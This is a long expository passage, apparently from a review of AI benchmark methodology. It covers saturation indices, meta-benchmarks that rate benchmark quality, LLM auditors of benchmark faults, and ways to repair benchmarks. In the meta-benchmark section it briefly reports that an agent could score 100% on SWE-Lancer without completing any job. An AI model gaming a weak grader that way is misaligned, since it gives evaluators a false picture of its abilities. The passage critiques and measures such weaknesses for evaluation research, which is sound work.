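Reading the items that the leading models still fail helps tell these cases apart. If the models all fail the same few items and those items are faulty, the task is probably solved. If the failures are mostly in one skill, such as handling large numbers, the average score hides a weakness. Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores for separate groups of items.

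In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel say the worst case is saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems, because people may believe a question about a model's abilities is settled when it is not. They are especially concerned about regulations that name fixed lists of benchmarks, since governments often cannot update these lists as fast as the benchmarks lose their value.

### The saturation index

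Akhtar and colleagues compare the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. For a benchmark with *n* items, the calculation has four steps.

1. Take the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, as proportions.
2. Replace *n* with an effective test size, *n*^0.5, which is its square root.
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the scores: SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^0.5 ).
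4. Divide the gap by this standard error to get *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues divide it into five categories: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

Suppose the best model scores 95% on 500 items and the fifth scores 92%. The effective test size is √500, or about 22.4, so the standard error is √( (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 22.4 ) = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. Dividing the 3-point gap by the standard error gives *R* = 0.41. The index is exp(−0.17), or about 0.85, which puts the benchmark in the high category.

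The square root in the second step has a large effect. With the same scores but all 500 items in the formula, the standard error is 1.6 points, *R* is 1.93 and the index is about 0.02, which is in the low category.

Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and an index near zero. But large benchmarks do measure more precisely, so this is more a practical choice than a statistical one. Some reduction is reasonable where items share a source and models tend to get them right or wrong together. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP was three times the simple one, which makes its effective size a ninth of its real size. The square root shrinks large benchmarks much more than that, since it treats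 10,000 items as 100.

### How far to trust the categories

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depended on these choices. When they used the full number of items, the rank correlation with the original index was 0.92, so the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they ignored test size, the correlation was 0.88 and 14 benchmarks kept their category. The original index had put 14 in the very high category, so probably almost all the others had moved up into it. When they used the third-best model instead of the fifth, 48.3% stayed in the same category.

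The paper concludes that the order is stable and that most changes are between neighbouring categories. The correlations support the claim about the order, but several examples in the appendix move by more than one category. The first three columns of numbers below come from the appendix, and the last two are calculated from them. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult expert questions.

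| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index | Index with the full number of items | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | Below 0.0001 (very low) | 4.2 |
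| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | Below 0.0001 (very low) | 8.7 |

The order is the same with either formula, but MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench drop by three categories and TruthfulQA by two.

Using the full number of items with the same categories would be no better. Suppose five models are equally good and their errors are independent. Their scores would still differ by chance, with an average gap between the highest and lowest of about 1.6 ordinary standard errors of a difference. A gap of that size gives an index of about 0.07, so the benchmark would usually be classed as having low saturation even though the models are equally good.

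A more direct test is whether the gap between the first and fifth models is larger than luck would produce if all five were equally good. Luck alone would produce a gap of more than 2.7 ordinary standard errors only 5% of the time. By this standard, LiveBench and MATH-500 could not separate the first model from the fifth. LiveCodeBench just could, despite being in the high category, and the other two did so easily. The 3-point gap in the worked example is 1.9 standard errors, so that benchmark does not reliably separate its leaders, and 0.85 describes it better than 0.02.

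The boundary of the high category matches this test when a benchmark has about 440 items. On larger benchmarks, the index overstates saturation. If the first model scores 90% on 10,000 items and the fifth scores 88%, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and almost certainly real, but the index is 0.82. On much smaller benchmarks, the index can understate saturation.

Both calculations treat the models as if they had answered different items. An evaluator with each model's results on every item can make the paired comparison described earlier, which is more precise. For two models chosen in advance, a lead of 95% to 92% on 500 items is statistically significant if both models fail at least three of the same items. A benchmark can therefore look saturated on a leaderboard that shows only average scores, even when the item-level results would show a significant difference between the models.

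The index also doesn't measure how close the leading models are to the highest achievable score, which is half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling and only the gap between the leading models affects the index. This is why LiveBench has an index of 0.99 at a score of 79%, although they describe it as stagnated. A high index shows that the leading models have similar scores, and an evaluator still has to check whether those scores are near the highest achievable one.

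The formula covers only the uncertainty from the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from LLM judges need their own error estimates. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to seven writing benchmarks, even though evaluators of writing rely heavily on such judges.

### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports from major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others from widely cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear rules and usable leaderboards. Benchmarks from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five reports. They then added some benchmarks of underrepresented types, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 benchmarks are well known, so the results may not apply to obscure ones.

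Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation. "Nearly half" is a rough figure because the categories depend so much on the formula, and it also includes stagnated benchmarks. The paper's example scores come from 2025 models, such as o3 and GPT-5.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and in 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but this trend alone was not statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that included all the properties, but that regression fitted many terms to only 60 benchmarks, so its close fit is weak evidence that the pattern would hold for others.

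A benchmark's age could matter because developers have had longer to train and tune models for it, or simply because models have improved since its items were chosen. Akhtar and colleagues favour the first explanation, but acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause.

Benchmarks with more items had lower saturation, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items. With scores of 95% and 92%, the index is 0.93 for 100 items and 0.48 for 10,000. More items do help to separate models, because they reduce the standard errors of the scores, but the correlation is not independent evidence of this.

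Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This is the study's most useful finding for designers, but it is tentative because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and only 24 of the 60 benchmarks were written by experts alone. The result may also be due to experts writing harder questions, in which case other ways of writing hard questions might work as well.

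Several other properties made no clear difference:

- **Answer format.** Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or similar questions.
- **Language.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- **Templates.** Benchmarks that generate items from fixed patterns did not differ significantly from the rest.
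- **Popularity.** The number of citations had no significant effect after the researchers accounted for age.

Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no visible benefit from keeping test sets private, and they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. However, their sample had only 8 private benchmarks, compared with 52 public ones. If 4 of 8 private benchmarks are saturated, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit. The result does fit the argument that secrecy prevents models from memorising items but does not stop them from getting better at the task.

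The counts in this comparison also differ between versions of the paper. The February 2026 preprint and the version published at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, both count 52 public and 8 private benchmarks, while a later copy counts 56 and 4. With only 4 private benchmarks, the evidence about secrecy would be even weaker. The later copy also replaces MBPP and VizWiz from the preprint's list with GLUE and FrontierMath. The main results, including the 29 saturated benchmarks, are the same in all three versions.

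Under the preprint's definition, a benchmark was saturated if the models could not be distinguished and future improvements were impossible. The conference version requires only that further improvements are not statistically distinguishable. This is easier to apply, because nobody can prove that a better score is impossible.

Akhtar and colleagues had to combine leaderboards that used different harnesses and were often out of date. Differences between harnesses can widen the gap between the first and fifth scores, which makes a benchmark look less saturated than it is. A team measuring saturation on its own benchmark can avoid this by running five current models in one harness.

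### These items or items like them

Whether a benchmark still separates two models also depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare their accuracy on the benchmark's own items or on all similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls these *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*.

Suppose one model always solves the same 475 of 500 items and another always solves the same 460. The first model's benchmark accuracy is then certainly 3 points higher. If the 500 items are a sample from a larger population, the unpaired 95% interval for the difference in generalized accuracy runs from about 0 to 6 points. The benchmark separates the models on its own items but may not show which would do better on new ones. Benchmark accuracy is still the right measure if only those items matter, for example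 if a company wants to know which model best fills in its 500 standard forms.

NIST explains that the simple standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The formula counts variation in item difficulty as uncertainty, but that variation adds none when the items are fixed. An evaluator who uses these intervals may conclude that two models are tied on a benchmark when repeated runs on its items would show a clear difference.

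Keller and colleagues also recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, a type of regression that other fields have long used. In a simple version, each language model has an ability and each item has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability − difficulty.

The regression estimates these values from the results of many models at once and treats the items' difficulties as a sample from a wider population. Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from the ordinary average but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about the data, which the method offers some ways to check.

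The estimated difficulties can help explain why a benchmark has stopped separating models. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Adding questions that people consider hard may therefore not delay saturation, so designers should test the questions on models first.

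The method also separates differences between questions from a model's inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. On one, which asks about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, which asks whether a logical argument is valid, scores varied less from question to question, but the models were less consistent on each one. More runs per question would help most with the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

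### The rise of scores on FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark can now go from almost unsolved to saturated in little more than a year. FrontierMath's hardest problems are in Tier 4, and some take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of 48, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

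The first and last scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrects or removes 19 of the original problems. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a model that solved every sound problem in the original set would have scored only 62%. But the best model of July 2025 solved at most about 8% of the sound problems, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

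It is also natural to suspect contamination, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what we would expect from contamination, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra's score means it failed at most about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems that remained in the corrected set.

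Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated only when several leading models are tied, so one model near the maximum is not enough. If the fifth-best model scored 70% on the 43 problems, their index would be about 0.12, in the low category. The tier could still rank the weaker models, but it could not show that any future model was better than GPT-6 Astra. That is enough to call a benchmark saturated if it is meant to track the best models, but the index does not detect this kind of saturation.

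Whether a benchmark is saturated can also depend on the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC-AGI series, with a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this score came from a harness with features designed by OpenAI. On the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models, the model scored 62.7%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

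Models also have much left to solve in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests five systems on 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which software can check the proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. If the other four systems solved nothing, the saturation index would be about 0.78, in the high category. The models would be nearly tied because the problems are too hard for all of them, and almost the whole scale would be left for better models.

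## Benchmarks that test benchmarks

A *meta-benchmark* is a repeatable test of benchmarks, or of the tools that write or audit them. Some meta-benchmarks are rubrics that score how well developers designed and documented a benchmark. Others use models' results to measure how well a benchmark ranks models. Researchers also test how well language models write benchmarks and how well they audit them. BenchJack automates this kind of auditing.

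### Quality rubrics

In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, which they drew from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. The criteria cover design (14), implementation (11), documentation (18) and maintenance (3). One design criterion is whether a benchmark's developers define the ability they are testing. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its developers only mention the issue and 0 otherwise. At least two members of the team reviewed each benchmark and agreed on its scores.

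MMLU had the lowest average score, 5.5, while the science test GPQA had 11.0, yet developers often report the two side by side. The benchmarks were weakest on implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce their published results, and the developers of 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

In *MEQA*, Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) made a similar rubric for question-and-answer benchmarks, with 44 sub-criteria scored from 1 to 5. Three people applied it to nine cybersecurity benchmarks. They gave identical scores on more than 80% of the sub-criteria and differed by at most one point on the rest. The benchmarks' average scores ranged only from 2.7 to 3.6. Most benchmarks scored well on reproducibility and badly on statistics and on testing several wordings of a prompt.

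The same team tried GPT-4o as a rater. They gave it a written explanation of how well a benchmark met each sub-criterion, and it assigned a score. Its scores mostly matched the human ones, but they were higher when the benchmark's authors wrote about their work in a positive tone.

Rubrics for benchmarks mainly cover what an outsider can verify. Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity because judging it would take a detailed analysis by experts in each field. They also left out resistance to gaming. A benchmark can therefore score well on a rubric and still contain many errors. FrontierMath's developers could have claimed full marks for involving experts even though 42% of the problems were faulty.

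All 46 criteria have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the tested ability. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the score by meeting the easy criteria, but argue that the benchmark would still improve. This is a good reason to use the rubric as a checklist for developers, but a weaker reason to use the scores to decide which benchmark to trust.

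A rubric can also contain conflicting or mistaken advice. MEQA gives high marks for private data under one sub-criterion and for public data under another. It also treats canary strings as a way to prove that models have not memorised the items, but canary strings cannot prove this.

### Measuring quality from models' results

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures to assess the quality of 15 benchmarks, based on the results of 11 open models. The models came from four families, each with versions of different sizes.

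*Ranking consistency* is how closely a benchmark's ranking of the models matches the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. It is calculated as the benchmark's average Kendall's *τ* with those other benchmarks. Kendall's *τ* is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so if two benchmarks agree on 50 and disagree on 5, *τ* is 45/55, or 0.82.

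*Discriminability* is how far apart the models' scores are:

discriminability = (standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

*Capability alignment* is based on inversions, which are cases where a smaller model answers an item correctly and a larger model from the same family gets it wrong. The four families provide ten such comparisons per item. The score is

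alignment = exp(−12 × share of comparisons that are inversions),

so a benchmark with no inversions scores 1 and one with 5% scores 0.55. The overall score gives alignment a weight of 0.4 and the other two measures 0.3 each, after rescaling consistency to run from 0 to 1. The table shows six of the 15 benchmarks. IFBench tests whether models follow instructions, and SIQA tests reasoning about social situations.

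| Benchmark | Range of models' scores | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0–53% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ARC | 56–95% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 49–87% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| IFBench | 11–32% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27–71% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA | 24–53% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

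The measures often conflict. AIME 2024 has the best overall score of the 15 benchmarks but agrees least with the others. ARC ties for the highest consistency but has the lowest discriminability. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on the weight given to each measure.

Discriminability has two faults. Its formula divides by the mean score, which favours hard benchmarks. The models' scores span 38 points on MATH-500 and only 21 on IFBench, but IFBench's discriminability is almost twice as high because its scores are lower. The formula also ignores the number of items. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the 2-point threshold. If two equally good models each had a 50% chance of solving each problem, their scores would differ by more than the threshold about 90% of the time.

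A test's alignment score depends on its difficulty and format as well as the quality of its items. An impossible test gets a perfect score, because there can be no inversions if the smaller model solves nothing. Guessing lowers the score. If two models guess on a question with four options, there is about a 19% chance (0.25 × 0.75) that only the smaller one is right. A sound multiple-choice test that was too hard for every model would then have an alignment of about 0.11. A test that revealed a real weakness of larger models would also get a low score.

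Qian and colleagues used alignment and discriminability to choose about 35% of the items, and these ranked the models much as the full benchmarks did (*τ* = 0.93). But random selections of the same size did nearly as well, averaging 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The chosen items had a clearer advantage in stability, as rankings from repeated samples agreed with one another more closely when the items were chosen this way (0.69) than when they were chosen at random (0.59).

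### Items that strong models get wrong

Researchers can also measure the discrimination of a single item. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEval*, assume that a model either knows the answer to a multiple-choice question or doesn't. Each option has some plausibility to a model that doesn't know. The item's discrimination, *d*, is the extra plausibility that the correct option has for a model that does. If a question has four options that are equally plausible without knowledge, the chance that a knowing model picks the correct one is

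e^*d* / (e^*d* + 3).

When *d* is 0, this is 25%, the same as guessing, so the item provides no information. When *d* is 2.2, it is 75%. When *d* is −1, it falls to 11%, so the models that should know the answer do worse than guessing. A wrong reference answer or a clue that helps weaker models can cause this.

The team estimated these values from the results of 213 models on five benchmarks, using 80% of the models to fit the method and the rest to test it. The items with the highest discrimination ranked models much as the whole benchmark did, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning) had many items with negative discrimination. Weighting MuSR's items by discrimination moved two of the ten leading models by five places.

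Auditors can use the method to decide which items to read first, but a low value does not prove that an item is faulty. The method compares each item with the models' results on the other items, so if most of a mathematics test measured reading comprehension, the few items that measured mathematics could look faulty. The method also predicted models' scores on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark from about 2.5% of its items, with an average error of 1.2 points, but those predictions also reflect any faults in the full benchmark.

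Statistics of this kind can also miss a weak grader, because a benchmark can separate models well on their ordinary attempts and still be easy to cheat. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks benchmarks partly by how well they separate models and how widely developers use them. It places SWE-Lancer second, with a nearly perfect score for separating models. But Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing a job.

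### Agreement between benchmarks

Developers of a new benchmark often compare its results with those of an established one. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) is about how to make such comparisons properly. It is the older of two unrelated works called BenchBench.

The correlation between two benchmarks' rankings depends on which models the developers include. Suppose two benchmarks both put five strong models above five weak ones, but order the models within each group at random. Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain one strong and one weak model, and the benchmarks agree on all of these. They agree on about half of the other 20. Kendall's *τ* is then about 0.56 for all ten models, but about zero for the five strong ones. A moderate correlation over a wide range of models may therefore provide no evidence that two benchmarks agree about the strongest models.

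Disagreement between benchmarks can be a good sign. Scores on *LiveBench* (2024) correlated at 0.91 with those on Chatbot Arena and 0.88 with those on Arena-Hard. Two versions of GPT-4 did much better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, probably because GPT-4 was also Arena-Hard's judge. A benchmark that avoided this bias would agree less with Arena-Hard. When two benchmarks disagree, evaluators should find out why before deciding which one is at fault. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that helps with this by retrieving the individual items behind a difference in rankings.

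### How well models write benchmarks

The newer *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as writers of benchmark questions. It had six models write questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe or want). Some versions were in Chinese or called for questions about images, which made nine sets of tasks.

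The pipeline first summarises an existing benchmark as a "domain card", which lists its topics, typical terms and rules about language and images. Each writing model then produces about 300 items per set, with quotas for topic, format, difficulty and trick questions, and software requests more items when a quota isn't met. Finally, ten models answer the items. Fixed rules grade most answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the 22% that need a judge. Automatic checks and an LLM judge remove items that are ambiguous, have a wrong reference answer or break the rules.

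The writers produced 16,669 items, of which 14,893 passed the checks. For each writer, the researchers calculated the share of items removed and the average discrimination of the items that could be graded by fixed rules. Discrimination here is the correlation between answering an item correctly and doing well on the others. Two people also looked for fatal flaws in a sample of the items.

| Writer | Items removed | Average discrimination | Items with a fatal flaw, according to either person |
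|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 1 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 2 of 25 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 0 of 22 |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 | 2 of 25 |

Writers that produced more invalid items tended to separate the answering models less well, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many items look hard only because they are ambiguous or wrong. That is plausible, but six writers are too few to establish the pattern. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.95 to +0.39, and without GPT-5 mini, which was best on both measures, the correlation falls to about −0.15.

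Answering well was also weakly correlated with writing good tests, with a rank correlation of 0.37. If this correlation was calculated from the six main writers, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.9. GPT-6 Astra's results on TestSuiteBench are better evidence that the two skills differ.

The best writer also depended on the subject. Qwen3-Next had the lowest average discrimination overall but the highest on computer science in Chinese. Evaluators who need items on one subject should therefore test possible writers on that subject.

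The human check was too small to confirm that the automatic checks removed the right items. The two people gave the same verdict on 97.3% of 146 items, but nearly all of those shared verdicts were that the item was sound. Five items had a fatal flaw according to at least one person, and the agreement rate implies that only one of the five was flagged by both. The correlation between the writers' flaw rates in the human check and their removal rates was 0.46, with an interval from −0.57 to 1.

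### How well models find faults

Researchers need a benchmark with known faults to measure how many faults an auditor misses. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which uses faults for which benchmark developers have published corrections. The auditing agent receives the uncorrected task and has to find what is wrong with it.

An auditing agent gets credit for flagging a faulty task only if it identifies the actual fault. Suppose 40 tasks are faulty, and an agent flags 36 of them but describes the actual fault in only 16. Its detection rate is 90% if we count flags, but 40% if we count correct explanations. A developer who followed the other 20 flags would look for the wrong problem. In the study, counting flags overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points.

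GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found the right cause in about 35 to 60% of cases on SWE-bench and on two sets of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Agents were more useful for faults in the text of a task than for faults in its software environment, which still required human expertise. When GPT-5.4 could use the harness, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake.

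These rates measure only how many faults an auditor misses. An auditor that flagged every task would miss none, so evaluators also need to know how many of its reports are wrong. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its auditor found critical problems in more than 25.7% of tasks across many benchmarks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. This is weak evidence that the flags were correct, because removing sound but difficult tasks would also raise scores.

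False alarms are hard to count because lists of known faults are rarely complete. A real fault that is missing from the list looks like a false alarm when an auditor reports it, so someone has to check the findings that aren't on the list. For *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the developers of the audited benchmark did this and confirmed 12 faults that an automatic auditor had reported.

The list may also favour certain faults. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the help of automatic checks and LLM judges. An auditor tested on those 28 tasks would mostly face faults that language models can already find, so its measured detection rate could be too high.

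### Who tests the meta-benchmarks?

A sceptic can argue that testing benchmarks with meta-benchmarks only moves the problem. If benchmarks need testing because they saturate, leak into training data and contain errors, then meta-benchmarks need testing for the same reasons, and so does whatever tests them. On this view, each new layer adds work and a false sense of security.

The newer BenchBench already shows signs of saturation. On three of its nine sets, the answering models got 77% to 91% of each writer's items right on average. Most of these models were small, cheap ones from 2025. A panel of today's leading models would probably answer almost everything correctly, so the items could no longer tell them apart.

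Meta-benchmarks can leak into training data too, because developers publish corrections to their benchmarks, often on GitHub, and later models may train on them. An auditor trained on the corrected version of a task can report the fault from memory, so its score would overstate how well it can audit a new benchmark. Researchers can reduce this risk by using only faults that became public after the auditor's training cutoff.

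Consistency is the easiest score to game because it rewards agreement with other benchmarks. A developer who rewords the items of an existing benchmark will get almost the same ranking of models, and therefore a high consistency score, without measuring anything new. A benchmark of an ability that other tests neglect may rank the models differently and get a low score. If developers chose benchmarks by consistency alone, they would end up with many versions of the same test. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular, and use discriminability and alignment partly to offset this. But those two measures also come from models' answers to the benchmark's own items, so they can't show that the benchmark measures the intended ability.

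The opposing view is that the chain of checks doesn't have to go on forever. A shopkeeper can check a scale with a known weight instead of a second scale. Similarly, a meta-benchmark needs evidence from outside the benchmarks it judges, such as a planted fault, an expert's ruling, or a correct prediction about later performance.

This reply is strongest for individual faults, because they are much easier to confirm than to find. If a correct solution fails the grader, the item is faulty, even if the auditor that reported it is unreliable. *Veritas* (2026) describes a tool that runs deliberately damaged or slightly wrong answers through benchmarks' official graders. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of the 66 tasks it examined accepted a damaged answer. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, 57 of 146 tasks had weak checks. For 33 of these, the grader accepted a nearly right answer but rejected an agent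 that did nothing, so the do-nothing test recommended earlier would have missed them.

Expert rulings are less certain. According to *every benchmark is broken*, tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review each, yet nearly a third were faulty. Experts are more reliable when they judge a specific claim, such as that a test requires a file name missing from the instructions, than when they search a whole task for faults.

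The most relevant evidence for a test's construct validity is that its results predict later performance, but such evidence is also the rarest. Researchers compared the rates of misbehaviour predicted by OpenAI's simulated conversations with the rates after release, and the simulations passed. None of the rubrics or statistical measures described above has had a similar test. MetaEval predicts scores on the rest of the same benchmark, and Qian and colleagues checked their selected items on three additional models, but with the same benchmarks. A stronger test would check whether benchmarks rated higher for quality are better at predicting results in real work, such as how often maintainers accept a model's code.

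The sceptic's argument is therefore stronger against overall quality scores than against tools that find faults. A developer can confirm a reported fault and fix it without trusting the auditor, but can only check a high score on a rubric or for consistency by comparing it with performance outside the benchmark.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Evaluators can estimate how many faults the auditor misses by planting faults of their own, since confirming the faults it reports does not show this. They copy the benchmark and damage some sound items, for example by changing a reference answer, deleting a necessary detail from a description or weakening a unit test. The auditor then examines the copy without knowing which items they changed. Because evaluators can plant new faults each time, the auditor cannot have learned them in training. It must not have access to the original, or it could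 find the planted faults by comparing the two versions.

Suppose an auditor finds 24 of 40 planted faults and 18 real ones that people have confirmed. It found 60% of the planted faults. If real faults are equally easy to find, the 18 are also about 60% of the total:

estimated real faults = 18 / (24/40) = 30.

About 12 real faults would then remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 20 to 44 for the total.

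The estimate assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find, and this assumption matters more than chance variation. Planted faults are often cruder than real ones. A real fault might be a requirement that the task's writer left out because it seemed obvious. If the auditor finds only 40% of the real faults, the 18 it found imply a total of 45.

Evaluators can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each type of fault. Suppose 20 of the 40 planted faults were in the tasks' text and 20 in their software environments, and the auditor found 18 of the text faults but only 6 of the environment faults. If its 18 real findings include nine of each type, the estimate is 9/0.9 = 10 text faults and 9/0.3 = 30 environment faults. The total is 40, compared with 30 when the two types are pooled, and nearly all of the missed faults are in the software environments. A person should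 therefore check the environments first.

Two independent reviews allow a similar estimate without planted faults. For *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a manual check of 80 generated questions found six faulty ones. An LLM judge flagged five, including three of those six. If the judge's other two flags were also correct, and it caught about half of all faults, as it did with those found by people, this suggests ten faulty questions, or 12.5% rather than the 7.5% found manually. If the other two were false alarms, the estimate drops to six. The estimate will be too low if people and the judge tend to notice the same obvious faults, because the large overlap makes both reviews look more thorough than they are.

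## Repairing, replacing or retiring a benchmark

A benchmark that has saturated, leaked or contains faulty items may still be worth keeping. Evaluators can correct its items, add new ones, choose items to suit each model, combine it with other benchmarks, change the kind of measurement or retire it. They should usually consider these options in roughly that order, because the earlier ones tend to take less work and keep more of the old scores usable.

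### Correcting items and rescoring

Correcting a benchmark makes sense when a minority of its items are faulty and the sound ones still distinguish between the leading models. If a reference answer is wrong and evaluators kept every model's answers, they can fix the reference and rescore with little extra work. If they change a task's description or tools, they have to run every model again, because the old answers were for a different task.

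Some old models may be impossible to run again. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Some of the others were no longer public, some needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Corrected benchmarks therefore need a version number, so that readers don't compare scores from different sets of items.

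Correcting a benchmark can reveal that it has little left to measure, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested. Correcting a grader may take several rounds, as BenchJack's repeated audits showed.

### Adding fresh or harder items

Evaluators can add new items of the same difficulty to counter contamination, or harder items to counter saturation. Either kind takes as much work to write and audit as the original items. Harder items also change what a score means, since 60% on a harder test may reflect more ability than 80% on an easier one. Evaluators can avoid confusion by reporting scores on the harder items separately, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath's Tier 4.

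LiveBench renews its items regularly, so its scores are comparable over time only if the difficulty stays about the same. There seems to be little published evidence on whether it does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from an attempt to predict METR's time horizons from models' scores on single benchmarks. Predictions from LiveBench were worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. Shifting difficulty could explain this, but predictions from SWE-bench Verified, which has a fixed set of items, were just as bad, so the result is inconclusive.

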